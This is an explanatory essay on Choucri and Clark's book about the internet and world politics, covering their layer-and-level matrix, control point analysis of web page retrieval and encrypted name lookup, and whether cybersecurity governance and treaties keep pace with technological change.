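# Choucri and Clark's "International Relations in the Cyber Age": the co-evolution dilemma, its methods and its use for AI

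## The book and its map of the internet and world politics

*International Relations in the Cyber Age: The Co-Evolution Dilemma* (2019) is a book about how the internet and world politics change each other. Its authors, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), are Nazli Choucri, a political scientist who studies international conflict, and David D. Clark, a computer scientist who has helped lead the design of the internet since the 1970s. Each brought a standard scheme from their field. Political scientists sort explanations of events such as wars by "levels of analysis", from the individual up to the whole world. Engineers divide a network into "layers", from the cables up to the things people do with them. Choucri and Clark combine the two schemes in a grid, and their later methods build on it.

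Choucri and Clark use "cyberspace" to mean the world of connected computers, the information on them and the people who use them, with the internet at its core. Their thesis, stated in the chapter 1 excerpt on the Michael Dukakis Institute's *International Relations in the Cyber Age, the First Book Ever* page, is that cyberspace and the system of states now shape each other continuously, which they call co-evolution, but cyberspace changes much faster than the tools states have to regulate it. States therefore keep running into problems they can hardly anticipate or manage, and this mismatch is the co-evolution dilemma. The first five of the twelve chapters build a joint picture of cyberspace and international relations. The other seven use it to locate power, through a method called control point analysis, and to examine security, governance and possible futures.

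The book grew out of Explorations in Cyber International Relations, a research project that MIT ran with Harvard. According to SiliconANGLE's *The governance system needs to be inclusive, acknowledge the state system* (2014), Choucri traced the project's start to a call for proposals from Minerva, the US Defense Department's social science programme, which led to five years of funding. The money came through the Office of Naval Research, according to MIT News' *Modeling cyberspace control worldwide*. The writing sometimes reflects its military readership, as when Clark (2010), in *Characterizing Cyberspace*, considers the advantage of "out-innovating" an enemy, but the analytical scheme does not depend on the project's military ties.

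Clark's 2010 paper supplied the layers. By August 2011 Choucri and Clark had a joint draft, which is listed in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Readings*. In *Integrating cyberspace and international relations*, Choucri and Clark (2012) then set out the dilemma. They argued that cyberspace had moved from "low politics", the routine business of government, into "high politics", the matters of national security and core institutions that states consider critical. They also argued that scholars had few concepts for what happens when cyberspace and international relations collide, and needed at least a map of the joint domain.

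The manuscript was complete by 2015. *The Final Report* (Choucri, 2015) lists twelve chapters with nearly the same titles as in the published book, but groups them into three parts instead of two. MIT Press published the book in April 2019 (some reviews give 2018). Much of the thinking is therefore older than the publication date suggests, although Choucri and Clark updated at least the opening chapter, which mentions Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

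### Four layers

Clark's 2010 paper divides cyberspace into four layers. From the bottom up:

- **Physical:** the machines and the links between them, such as servers, data centres, fibre and radio. These things sit somewhere, and so within somebody's jurisdiction. Their owners are easy to find, which is why telecommunications regulators have traditionally gone after them first.
- **Logical:** the standards and software that turn the machines into a service. One example is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as mit.edu into the numerical address of a computer.
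- **Information:** what people store, send and alter, such as web pages, videos, company records and search results.
- **People:** the users, who also decide by their habits what cyberspace becomes. Wikipedia exists because people contribute to it.

Clark emphasizes the logical layer most. The internet's designers could have used the same wires to build a closed system with one fixed function, like those used for air traffic control. Instead, they chose a general platform on which others could build further platforms. Many of the internet's strengths and weaknesses result from that choice and have very little to do with the physics of the equipment.

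The chapter 1 excerpt divides the layers more finely, into physical technology, data transfer, applications, information and users. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Layers and levels* (2011), a set of slides from the authors' course, goes further and splits the logical layer into three: the internet proper, which moves packets of data between addresses; services such as the DNS; and applications such as the Web or Facebook. The finer divisions are useful when a dispute depends on the differences between these layers, as when a government can block a domain name but cannot read what passes through an application.

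These layers are looser than the ones engineers normally use. In a strict design, each layer depends only on those beneath it. Clark says his scheme breaks this rule because people both use and create information. He also notes that software now assembles many web pages from a database only when a visitor requests them, which blurs the border between information and the logic beneath it. It is safer to treat the layers as categories than as a claim about cause and effect.

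### Four levels, and the grid

The levels of analysis come from Choucri's work. Her 2015 report describes four: the individual; the state, which aggregates individuals; the international system, made up of states and non-state actors; and the global system, which encloses the other three. The last two are easy to confuse. The course slides classify negotiation between governments over intellectual property as international, and spam, which can come from anywhere and bothers everyone, as global.

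The Cyber-IR matrix is a table that crosses the layers of the internet with the levels of world politics, and each cell is a place where somebody acts. In the slides' information row, privacy falls under the individual, censorship under the state, the takedown of copied material under the international system, and both spam and WikiLeaks under the global system. In the physical row, home wiring falls under the individual, and rules that make a network's owner share its facilities with competitors fall under the state. Choucri calls this crossing the "intersection principle", and it is meant to let an analyst ask who does what, and who gets what, at each point.

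Companies are hard to place because a person belongs to a state and a state to the international system, but a firm like Google belongs to no single level. The slides add two columns to address this, one for non-profit bodies and one for profit-seeking firms. An actor's place can still vary by country. The United States treats internet service providers as largely private, whereas China treats them as agents of the state. Two providers doing the same technical job can therefore fall in different columns, which will make their dealings with each other unequal.

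### Meeting a problem at its own layer

The excerpt draws one practical rule from the grid, that a problem arising at one layer needs a remedy at that layer and should not be pushed down to a lower one. This is because lower layers are more general. The part of the internet that moves packets treats a film, a love letter and a fraud alike. If a government blocks the address of an offending page, the page can move to another address, and the network will carry it just as well. The block may also cut off everything else at the old address. The course slides give a more cautious version of the rule, that remedies at other layers are often either ineffective or "blunt instruments".

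*Who controls cyberspace?* (Choucri and Clark, 2013) provides some support through four episodes, which it uses to show how little governments control. When WikiLeaks released US war logs and diplomatic cables, the files quickly moved to servers abroad. Pakistan's government, angry about one film trailer, blocked all of YouTube and briefly disrupted the site around the world. Egypt's government turned off the internet during the 2011 uprising, with little effect on the revolt. China blocked searches for "Egypt" and "Arab Spring", and had at least some success. The broad measures were ineffective or affected too much, and the one aimed at particular words did better. But four episodes picked as illustrations are weak evidence, and China differs from the other three cases in far more than its choice of layer.

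The course slides analyze spam in detail, and the grid below extends their approach to phishing. In this example, a criminal sends a message that appears to come from a bank, and the victim follows a link to a false page that collects their password. The grid merges the two upper levels and does not subdivide the logical layer.

| Layer | Individual | State | International and global | Firms and non-profits |
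|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Learn to doubt urgent requests | Prosecute the fraudster | Extradite suspects | Banks warn customers |
| Information | Report and delete the message | Outlaw the false page | Share lists of false pages | Mail providers filter; browsers warn |
| Logical | Use a login that works only on the genuine site | Order a block on the domain name | Agree standards for verifying senders | Registrars cancel the domain name |
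| Physical | None | Seize the server | Ask another state to seize it | Hosting firm disconnects the server |

The false message and the false page sit at the information layer, so the rule favours the second row. That seems right, within limits. A criminal who loses a server can rent another, and a new domain name costs very little, but a filter that recognises the fraud by its content can still catch it after it moves. The state's column is also weaker than it looks. According to work by Choucri and two colleagues quoted in MIT News, cybercrime often goes unpunished because victims don't report what seems minor or technical, the evidence vanishes quickly, and investigators struggle to locate the criminal.

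The logical row is harder to reconcile with the rule, however. Clark himself, in 2010, traced the internet's vulnerability to phishing to decisions at the logical layer. A login method that checks the site's address before releasing any secret stops the usual attack even when the victim is fooled, and it works at a layer below the deception. How the rule applies therefore depends largely on what it means for a problem to "arise" at a layer. The rule is a good warning against chasing individual frauds with blocks and seizures at lower layers, but a poor reason to leave the design of those layers unchanged.

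### How the layers depend on each other

The grid shows where actors stand but not who depends on whom. Vaishnav, Choucri and Clark (2012) tried to show these dependencies in *Cyber International Relations as an Integrated System*, and published a journal version in 2013. They listed 14 kinds of actor, from equipment makers to the World Trade Organization, and identified 66 functions that these actors must perform to count as actors of their kind. An internet provider, for example, must connect users to the internet. For each pair of functions, they asked whether one was fully or partly necessary for performing the other, and recorded the answers in a square table, with a one for yes and a blank for no.

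Twenty-six functions rely on the design of end devices such as phones and computers, more than rely on any other function. The two most dependent functions each rely on 30 others: a state's import of hardware and software, and a platform's provision of access to content. Platforms such as Google and Facebook need connections that other firms supply and material that users create.

Technical dependence mostly runs down the layers, since an application needs a working network. Economic dependence runs up them, since the platforms, devices and applications above the network give people a reason to pay its provider for a connection. Security depends on every layer at once. This is awkward for many states, because some of the actors they rely on for security are outside their jurisdiction. Censorship is similar, and Vaishnav and colleagues name China as the notable exception because it appears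 to have decided to control information at all layers. That decision probably explains more of China's success with search terms than the choice of layer does.

The entries rest on the authors' judgement, and a slight dependence counts the same as a vital one, so the totals rank functions only roughly. Choucri and Clark say they "scratched the surface". Still, the dependencies indicate whose cooperation a remedy will need, while the same-layer rule covers only where to put it. A filter for phishing pages belongs at the information layer, but it runs in a browser on a device, so the makers of both have to cooperate.

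### Seventeen conflicts on the map

The project also applied the layers to real cases. Choucri's 2015 report includes a table of 17 cyber conflicts and the layers that each one targeted. The table comes from the work of Alexander Gamero-Garrido, a research assistant at MIT, whose *Cyber conflicts in international relations* (2014) re-analysed the cases in an Atlantic Council book, *A Fierce Domain*, and added several more. The cases date from 1985 to 2013 and range from early break-ins and worms to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency.

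In a recount of the table's rows, 14 of the 17 conflicts involve the information layer, 11 the physical layer, ten the logical layer and seven the layer of users. The logical layer's total includes the Morris Worm of 1988, whose entry reads "application", a part of that layer. Five conflicts involve all four layers: the "patriotic hackers" case, the attacks on Estonia, the Russo-Georgian war, WikiLeaks, and Stuxnet with its relatives. Twelve involve more than one layer, which fits Clark's view that a defender who watches only one layer will miss attacks at the others.

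The coding followed a few rules of thumb. A distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, counted as both physical and logical, because it strains the equipment and stops it from carrying data. Espionage that did not disrupt equipment or software counted as information. An attack on a particular group usually counted as reaching users as well.

The table applies these rules inconsistently. In the Cuckoo's Egg affair of the 1980s, an intruder named Hess read data on US computers, and the table codes this as physical because the data sat on hardware. Stored data always sits on hardware, yet four later espionage cases count as information only. Planting malicious software is a logical attack in the entry for Solar Sunrise, a 1998 intrusion into US military systems, but a physical one in the entry for the break-in at the *New York Times*. Because Clark's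 borders are loose, two careful people could fill in the table differently, and the report gives no measure of agreement between coders.

The figure of 14 deserves particular caution because four of those cases are included only under the rule about espionage. For one of them, Chinese cyber espionage, other layers may also have been involved, but according to a footnote the sources gave too little detail to tell. The sample contains only conflicts notable enough for somebody to write up, so it doesn't show how often ordinary attacks hit each layer. The table also leaves half the matrix empty, since it has no column for levels. Nor does it record where defenders responded, which is needed to test the same-layer rule.

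Gamero-Garrido also found that private firms took part in attack or defence in 16 of the 17 cases, which is a decent argument for the extra columns in the course slides. Every major international case was tied to a conflict already under way in the physical world, so analysts who map only the technology would miss the dispute that led to the attack.

### A theory that sits beside the map

Choucri explains such quarrels with lateral pressure theory, which she and Robert North developed long before the project. The theory holds that growing populations and advancing technology raise a society's demand for resources and push it to extend its activities beyond its borders, where it runs into other societies doing the same.

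The project's report does not connect this way of thinking to the layers of the internet. Choucri's 2015 summary offers 15 propositions towards a new theory of international relations. The propositions cover demands and capabilities, actors that grow at different rates, and influences that pass between levels, but none of them mentions a layer. The matrix works without the theory, as the phishing example shows, so the gap matters little to someone who only wants to place a problem. It matters more to someone who wants to explain behaviour. A theory connected to the layers would have to explain why one expanding state lays cables while another sends engineers to the bodies that write technical standards.

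## How to trace who controls an action on the internet

To find out who could stop a particular page from reaching a particular reader, an analyst needs control point analysis, because neither the grid nor the table of dependencies shows this. A control point is a step or component at which some actor can allow, block, watch or alter what happens. The analyst finds these points and names the actors who hold them. Choucri and Clark present the method as new in their 2019 book, but by 2010 Clark had already sketched it and worked through the example of retrieving a web page.

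The idea grew from an older argument about design by Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2005). In *Tussle in cyberspace*, they pointed out that the parties with a stake in the internet often have opposed interests and that each pushes for its own. They called this "the tussle" and urged engineers to take it into account. In 2010 Clark added that the tussle is asymmetric because the parties have different powers. For example, a network operator can cut a connection but can't read a well-encrypted message, and the programmer who encrypted the message can't make the operator deliver it.

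### Three ways to look

Clark offers three methods, meant to complement each other. The analyst can list all the parts of the system and note who controls each. They can trace a common action and ask at every step whether anyone could interfere. Or they can list the powers of each actor.

A list of parts is most useful for catching things that users never notice, such as undersea cables. These carry about 95% of US international internet and phone traffic, according to research by Michael Sechrist and colleagues summarized in Choucri's 2015 report. Someone tracing a request for a web page would record that a router forwarded it, but could easily miss that it crossed an ocean through a cable that someone owns.

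The list has its own gaps, wherever its compiler forgets something, and Clark recommends tracing partly to find them. A compiler would probably include the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites, but would have to follow a request through to see that browser makers decide which of those organizations to trust.

Examining each actor in turn reveals power that is spread over many steps or was used long ago. The designer of the operating system doesn't appear in Clark's web trace, although the browser runs on that software throughout. The designers of email used their power long before any given message is sent, when they decided that headers, such as the sender and recipient, would stay readable even if the body is encrypted. Readable headers reveal much about who writes to whom, but they also let people have somebody else filter their spam.

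Where to start depends on the question. If people in one country can't access a site, starting with the trace is quickest. Starting with the actors makes more sense for a question about one company's reach.

### Retrieving a web page

Clark's trace describes the web of 2010, and parts of it are now out of date. Suppose a reader clicks on a link to a newspaper article.

1. **The browser.** This is the program that fetches and displays pages, and it starts with the page's web address, or URL. Its maker could refuse to open certain addresses. Clark mentions past claims that some browsers did so, but did not think it a major concern. The reader can switch browsers, and anyone can inspect the code of an open-source one such as Firefox.

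2. **The name lookup.** The browser needs the numerical address of the newspaper's server, so it asks a DNS server called a resolver. In 2010 the reader's internet service provider (ISP) usually ran the resolver. Whoever runs it can return a false address or none at all. Hotels use this power to send guests to a payment page, and criminals who break into resolvers use it to send people to fakes. Higher up, a non-profit body called ICANN oversees which endings, such as .com, can exist. The reader can choose a different resolver, and the certificate check in step 4 can expose a false answer.

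3. **The route.** The request travels as packets through a chain of routers, machines that forward each packet towards its destination. The ISPs that own them can drop a packet or send it to the wrong machine, which gives them what Clark calls "absolute control" over whether the reader gets through. Encrypting the content doesn't prevent this, because routers still need to read the address. A virtual private network (VPN) does more. It encrypts the final address too and sends everything to a trusted relay, such as a server at the reader's employer, which then releases the traffic as if it had started there. An ISP can still block the relay.

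4. **The certificate check.** If the site uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, its server returns a certificate that attests to its identity. An organization called a certificate authority has signed it. The browser can then detect a wrong turn at the resolver or on the route. But some authorities check more carefully than others before they sign, and the browser's maker decides which of them the browser trusts. MIT issued certificates from outside the standard list, and visitors to its sites got strange error messages. Clark also observed that most users didn't understand such warnings and often carried on to the wrong server.

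5. **The server.** The newspaper's server finds the article, or assembles it on request, and sends it back. The publisher decides what to send, which is less than full control over what the reader sees.

6. **The return journey.** Any ISP on the path can divert an unencrypted page to a machine that rewrites it. Some ISPs reformatted pages to fit small phone screens, and some replaced the publisher's advertisements with their own. HTTPS prevents both, since an ISP can't read what is encrypted or alter what is signed without detection.

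7. **Embedded content.** The page contains the addresses of further items, often advertisements on other companies' servers, and the browser repeats the whole process for each one. An advertising firm, or a criminal who has broken into it, can deliver malicious software this way, and the newspaper's server has no means of checking. HTTPS is no help here, because it will deliver a malicious advertisement as faithfully as an honest one. The publisher can only choose its suppliers with care.

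Most websites now use HTTPS, which encrypts pages, so ISPs have largely lost the power to rewrite them. Browser makers have gained some power, because their lists of trusted certificate authorities now matter more. Anyone who uses the method should expect shifts like this, since defending against one actor usually means relying on another.

The contest can also go through several rounds, with each side responding to the other's moves. Mina Rady, whose work Choucri's report summarizes, studied this in Egypt and Iran, where people got around censorship with Tor, a network of relays that hides who is communicating with whom. Rady concluded that Tor's technical design determined how the conflict escalated.

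### China, the United States and Google

The project applied the same kind of trace to the United States, China and Google. According to Choucri's report, Clark's comparison found that the two countries have different control policies and mechanisms, and it also established how Google exerts control. The report only outlines these findings, but other sources supply much of the missing detail.

China's government acts at many steps, often through companies that need its permission to operate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Internet Providers and the 'Great Firewall of China'* describes how this worked in the 2000s. At least twelve agencies enforced the rules. ISPs needed a licence from a ministry, and had to keep complete records of customers' use for 60 days and hand them over on request. The state also ran computers that constantly scanned for banned content. The "Great Firewall"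 also gives the government control over the route by filtering traffic between China and the rest of the world.

Google's dispute with China in 2010 shows how these powers work together. According to an American Society of International Law article, Google stopped offering general searches on its Chinese site and automatically redirected visitors to its Hong Kong site, which did not censor results. The search engine was now outside the Great Firewall, but China still controlled the route to it from inside. Its filters could block users' searches and the pages in the results unless users had encryption or another workaround. China also had power over the company through its licence. Chinese officials then indicated that the redirect was unacceptable and that they would not renew the licence, and in June Google replaced the redirect with a link that users had to click.

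The US government controls few of the points in the trace, because private companies run most of the network. It works mainly through law, and how the law applies can depend on small technical facts. *How DNS over HTTPS is Reshaping Privacy, Performance, and Policy* (Borgolte, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) describes one such case. US law distinguishes "telecommunications services" from "information services", which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates more lightly. In 2018 the FCC put internet access in the lighter category, partly because most ordinary customers rely on their ISP's name lookup. The government's power to direct the companies that run the routers therefore depended partly on who provided name lookup.

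Google's products are involved in several steps of the trace, although the company cannot license or fine anyone. Clark noted in 2010 that its search engine has a high degree of control over which results people see and in what order. Google also makes the Chrome browser and runs a public DNS resolver, whose address, Borgolte and colleagues point out, it built into its Chromecast devices. Its influence comes from design and default settings, and extends to any country where people use its products. China's influence reaches more deeply into each company, but mostly within its own territory. When the two came into conflict in 2010, Google could not keep its redirect in place, even though it controlled its own search engine.

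### How governments reach the control points

The licence is one example of how governments shape the internet indirectly. According to Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, governments can regulate, buy equipment and services, fund research, help set standards, and try to lead by less formal means. These tools work by influencing the actors who have direct control, such as ISPs. Clark therefore asks who those actors are, what options they have, and how others can influence them.

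For each control point, the analyst also notes who holds it and who can put pressure on the holder. At the name lookup, for example, the holder might be an ISP, and a court might put pressure on it by ordering it to block a site. A government that wants to block a page usually needs a company to do it, though the Chinese state's monitoring computers are a control point that a government holds itself.

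Pressure doesn't work well on a company abroad. *Infrastructural power*, an article on how states seek control of the internet, lists six strategies that governments use on such points:

- subsidize new parts of the network that bypass the point
- add a layer around it that neutralizes it
- break it up
- spread its governance among more parties
- hijack it
- create smaller, local alternatives

For instance, a government whose citizens depend on a foreign resolver could fund a domestic one. Several of these strategies change the network itself, so they go further than the indirect influence Clark describes.

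### How encrypted name lookup moved a control point

A trace goes out of date when engineers change the system, as they did with the name lookup. Traditional lookups travel unencrypted, so anybody along the path can see which sites a person is looking up. A newer standard, DNS over HTTPS, sends the lookup through an encrypted web connection. When Borgolte and colleagues studied it, the standard was still new and was most commonly built into browsers such as Firefox and Chrome, which could send lookups to a resolver run by a company such as Cloudflare or Google instead of the user's ISP.

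That arrangement brings new actors into step 2 of the trace. The browser's maker chooses the default resolver, and the resolver's operator sees the lookup and answers it. The ISP can no longer read or falsify the answer, which weakens some services that relied on this ability, including parental controls, malware detection and the blocking of illegal sites. Three browsers accounted for over 80% of web use at the time, so a few companies' default settings could determine which resolver most people used.

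Users gain some privacy, but Borgolte and colleagues describe the net effect as a change in who can observe lookups and make money from them. They also worry about competition, because some resolver operators run content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to users. Rival networks often estimate a user's location from that of the resolver, so a poorly placed resolver can make them slower, perhaps without anybody intending it. A regulator would find it hard to measure the advantage this gives the resolver's operator.

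The choice of resolver also affected speed. The researchers loaded web pages over a fast university connection and compared encrypted lookups with the university's ordinary ones. Cloudflare's service was about as fast, while Google's, which was then experimental, and Quad9's were typically slower. When they added delay, limited the speed and dropped 0.5% of packets to imitate a 4G mobile connection, encrypted lookups fell further behind. A default that suits people with good connections may therefore be worse for those without them. These speeds and market shares date from 2019, but it still matters who sets the default and who answers the lookup.

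By changing a technical setting, browser makers also weakened the FCC's legal argument that name lookup is an essential part of internet access. That argument is hard to maintain if a browser can replace the ISP's lookup without the customer noticing.

The ISP still has some control because it carries the packets. Without a VPN, it can see the numerical address that the reader connects to and block it. If a browser encrypts lookups but still sends them to the ISP's resolver, the ISP can answer them as before, and only eavesdroppers lose access to them.

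Analysts can also apply the method to a design before anybody builds it. This may be its best use, because engineers can still change the design before companies and users depend on it. Clark tried the method on several proposals for a future internet. In content-centric networking, a computer requests a piece of information by name instead of contacting a particular machine. Routers would then read the names of what people requested, and Clark judged that ISPs might gain power at the expense of everyone else. Another proposal would divide the physical network into many virtual ones, each with its own rules. That might leave the owners of the equipment with so little control that they had no reason to enter the business.

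### Capacity, will and power

In 2010 Clark called the method "not a well-developed and rigorous methodology" but a set of tools for thinking rigorously about one aspect of a system. It has no rule for deciding when a control point is significant, or how far to follow the chain of people who can influence its holder. Two analysts could therefore get different results, as with the table of cyber conflicts. Choucri is more confident in her report, writing that the project's results show who controls access, how, where and "with what effect". A trace alone doesn't support the last part, because it shows only what an actor could do. To learn the effect, one has to look at what happened when somebody did it.

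A trace also doesn't show whether an actor wants to use its power. Facebook let other companies build applications on its platform but reserved total discretion to disable any that broke its policies. In 2010, Clark thought those policies looked benign but warned that they could change. He also recalled that Xerox held the patent on Ethernet, a technology for local networks, and promised not to charge for it so that it could become a standard. Both systems were open partly because their owners allowed it. An analyst should therefore note what restrains each actor. Encryption that prevents an ISP from reading a message is a firmer restraint than a company's promise not to look. The workshop papers in Choucri's report distinguish who can control cyberspace from who will and who should, and control point analysis mainly identifies who can.

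The security scholar Myriam Dunn Cavelty makes a more basic objection, that Choucri and Clark don't carefully define power and control. They do have a working definition, since Clark looks for the power that actors gain by controlling key components of a system. An analyst can use this to decide where to look, but it counts cutting a connection, reading a message and choosing a default setting all as control, and gives no way to compare these very different abilities.

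Choucri and Clark introduced the method in 2012 to explain actors' relative power and influence. Google's dispute with China suggests that counting control points can't do this, because the outcome depended on how much Google wanted its licence, which a trace doesn't show. Dunn Cavelty's objection is therefore strong against claims about which actor is more powerful, but much weaker against a claim that a certain ISP could block a certain page. Someone using the method can avoid most of this problem by recording exactly what each actor can do, such as block, read, alter or redirect, and judging each actor's power separately.

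## How to judge whether governance keeps pace

Control point analysis shows who can act at a given moment, but the answer may not stay true for long. In 2018 the FCC based part of its reasoning on the ISPs' name lookup, and by 2019 browser makers were already replacing it. According to the co-evolution dilemma, this happens all the time, because the network changes faster than governments can write rules for it. Choucri (2024), in *Power and governance in the age of AI*, sets out most of the argument, and the book's first chapter and abstract supply the rest:

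1. Cyberspace and international relations depend on each other. Flows of data matter to states as much as flows of goods, and political pressure changes how the internet works.
2. Both systems keep changing, at different rates, and so do the parts within each.
3. Cyberspace changes faster than the tools states have to regulate it. States have written new rules and adapted old laws, but Choucri judges that this hasn't been enough.
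4. Neither system has a central authority. No government stands above sovereign states, and nobody runs cyberspace as a whole.
5. Companies therefore do what states cannot, and others come to accept the rules they make. This is private authority, and Choucri's worry is that it answers to nobody.
6. Weaker actors can now threaten stronger ones, including states, as Choucri and Clark put it in the book's abstract.

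The link between slow lawmaking and private authority looks weak. Choucri writes that companies fill a vacuum that states have left, but she and two colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the private sector built cyberspace, with American support and direction, and that non-state bodies have managed it ever since. Companies and engineers held authority before most governments wanted any. Slow lawmaking can at most explain why they kept it, so faster lawmaking wouldn't necessarily move it to the state.

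Rapid technological change does not always make a rule outdated. A law against fraud covers fraud by email even if it does not mention email. The change mainly affects rules that depend on details of the older technology.

The definition of the dilemma has changed. In 2012 Choucri and Clark described it mainly as a shortage of concepts. In the book it is a mismatch between rates of change, and in Choucri's 2024 essay its "core" is the legitimacy of unaccountable companies. Someone could accept any one of these definitions and reject the others, and evidence about timing can test only the book's version.

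### What drives co-evolution

Choucri names four processes that shape how the two systems change together.

- **Shared information:** people who face a common problem pool what they know. Her example is the creation of global standards bodies for the internet, which governments now have to deal with as institutions.
- **Overlapping networks:** the same organizations take part in both systems, as when governments and businesses cooperate on cybersecurity.
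- **Path dependency:** decisions in one system limit later choices in the other. In the 1990s, for instance, the US government left the management of domain names to ICANN. Governments that later wanted a say had to argue against an arrangement that already worked.
- **Self-organization:** order appears without a planner. Choucri's example is the geography of internet infrastructure. Each company builds where it suits the company, and together these choices determine which states have important equipment on their territory.

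The list helps explain why a change in either system forces the other to change. It doesn't explain why cyberspace would change faster, and path dependency can also slow cyberspace down. Email headers are still readable because of decisions engineers made decades ago, and the DNS dates from 1983. Applications change much faster than the logical layer beneath them, so any claim about the speed of "cyberspace" needs to specify a layer.

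### Why states struggle

Choucri's 2015 report lists seven features of cyberspace that strain sovereignty and jurisdiction:

- **Temporality:** things happen almost instantly.
- **Physicality:** distance and location hardly limit what people can do.
- **Permeation:** activity passes through borders and jurisdictions.
- **Fluidity:** patterns of activity keep shifting.
- **Participation:** people can join in politics more easily.
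- **Attribution:** it is hard to tell who did something.
- **Accountability:** the usual ways of holding people responsible don't work.

Only temporality and fluidity are about speed. A government that could pass a perfect law overnight would still have trouble identifying an attacker, and more trouble arresting one who lives abroad. These difficulties explain better than speed does how a small group can threaten a powerful state. Some of what Choucri and Clark attribute to pace is therefore a problem of jurisdiction, which faster regulation won't solve.

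The features are also matters of degree. China's internet filters restore something like a border, and in 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers by name with hacking American companies.

The 2015 report also calls the state system a "latecomer" to cyber governance and describes friction between older institutions, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and newer ones, such as ICANN. The ITU is a United Nations agency in which governments make the decisions. In ICANN, companies, engineers and users share in the decisions, and governments mostly advise. The dispute is therefore about who should have the final say. In 2014 Choucri told MIT News that this was one of two big international debates, along with one about security and espionage, and that the two were being discussed separately but needed to converge.

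Governments pressed their case at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Anyone with a stake could join the discussions, but only states could make decisions. The summit led to a larger security role for the ITU, which launched a global cybersecurity programme in 2007 and backed a response centre in Malaysia that opened in March 2009. The ITU did not win control of domain names. ICANN took over when the US government gave up its supervision of them in 2016. States as a group have gained much more influence over security than over running the network, so the consequences of arriving late have differed between the two.

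### A patchwork of response teams

The project's most detailed evidence on governance is about security. In *Institutional Foundations for Cyber Security*, Choucri, Madnick and Ferwerda (2013) compiled a census of the organizations that deal with online threats, from NATO to makers of antivirus software. They focused particularly on computer emergency response teams, groups of specialists who look for weaknesses, issue warnings and help contain attacks.

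Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team after the Morris Worm of 1988, with money from the US Defense Department. As the internet grew, one team could not handle all the incidents, so it turned to writing guidelines and coordinating other teams. By 2009 there were more than 200 recognized teams, with very different levels of funding and skill.

The teams largely chose their own roles. National teams respond first to attacks on civilian networks, but they have no power to shut down a criminal network or prosecute anyone. Some have a government mandate, while others have no legal basis and lead only because everyone else agrees that they should. Choucri and colleagues described the arrangement as a "security patchwork" that covers critical areas but not every known threat. They expected its organizations to react to crises more often than prepare for them.

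American crime figures come closest to showing governance falling behind. The Internet Crime Complaint Center, which the FBI helped to found, processed over 275,000 complaints in 2008 and referred 26% of them to law enforcement. Estimated losses had risen every year since 2005, while referrals had fallen substantially. That looks like a widening gap, but victims report only a small share of internet crime, and a change in what they report could change both figures.

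Other findings in the study point the other way. Cooperation had been increasing steadily, and Choucri and colleagues thought the growing number of institutions could be a sign that governments were taking the threat seriously. Choucri was gloomier in a 2015 summary, writing that coordination and shared responses "lag far behind" the growth in institutions. But that gap is between founding organizations and getting them to work together, and it could exist even if the technology did not change.

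Companies were not obviously quicker. Michael Siegel and a colleague at MIT built a simulation of how firms respond to attacks, which highlighted "sluggish" reactions. Firms patched their software after a breach and did little to anticipate the next one. Choucri told MIT News that firms also balked at sharing information because they feared liability. Private authority therefore does not guarantee speed, and the chapter 1 excerpt on the Michael Dukakis Institute's site raises the question of whether the organizations that manage cyberspace might be "out-evolved" as well.

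### Measuring the two speeds

To show that one system changes faster than another, an analyst needs a rate for each. The excerpt and the project's papers assert the difference but don't measure it. Part of the reason is that response teams counted incidents in different ways, had little money or motive to check their figures, and had no central body to collect them. The Carnegie Mellon team stopped publishing its statistics after the third quarter of 2008. In a recount of the 44 entries in the 2013 census, only four have a high rating for available data, and 27 have no available data.

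Choucri and colleagues suggested comparing countries' cybercrime laws with their arrest rates, and combining official figures with those from security companies. Either would help to show how well a country is coping at a given time. To show that it is falling behind, researchers would need the same figures year after year. In *Institutions for Cyber Security*, Choucri, Madnick and Koepke (2016) still described their aim as "an initial baseline".

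To judge whether governance keeps pace with a particular problem, it makes more sense to compare how long governments take to respond with how long the response remains useful than to rely on simple growth figures. A rule that takes three years to write is keeping pace if it works for 15 years, but not if people find a way around it within a year. The number of internet users has grown much faster than the number of treaties, but that doesn't show that governance is falling behind, because each new user doesn't require a new treaty.

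Response times vary enormously, as a few cases show.

| Starting point | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Morris Worm, November 1988 | First response team | Weeks |
| Attacks on Estonia, spring 2007 | NATO cyber defence centre, May 2008 | About a year |
| UN summit's security plan, December 2003 | Response centre in Malaysia, March 2009 | Just over five years |
| UN decision to draft a cybercrime treaty, December 2019 | Adoption of the text, December 2024 | Five years |

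The starting points aren't equivalent, since a worm, unlike a summit plan, is an emergency. Even so, it seems misleading to treat "the tools of the state" as if they all worked at the same speed. Governments can fund a technical team very quickly but take years to agree on a treaty.

Responses also differ in how long they last. The FCC's argument about name lookup was fragile because it depended on which company answered a query. The Carnegie Mellon team has survived for decades because its job, helping people deal with security failures, doesn't depend on any one technology.

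### Do states catch up?

Treaties are slow, so the dilemma should be most severe for them. The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in 2001, and it took effect in 2004. It defines offences, gives police powers to investigate them and commits its members to help each other. By September 2009, 26 countries had ratified it. Choucri and colleagues were unsure whether it could keep up, and observed that international law "generally lags behind" technology. They thought the convention's main value might be to prompt countries to pass their own laws.

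The Budapest Convention has lasted better than feared. Membership has grown to around 80 countries, and its main offences, such as breaking into a computer or intercepting private data, still make sense because they describe what a person does rather than which machine they use. When UN members drafted their own convention two decades later, they kept much the same core list of offences.

The UN General Assembly adopted that convention in December 2024. More than 60 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and others can sign until the end of 2026. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human rights groups and technology companies have criticized it mostly for letting governments collect and share electronic evidence under safeguards the critics consider weak. They fear that states will do too much, which is hard to fit into a theory about states that can't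 keep up.

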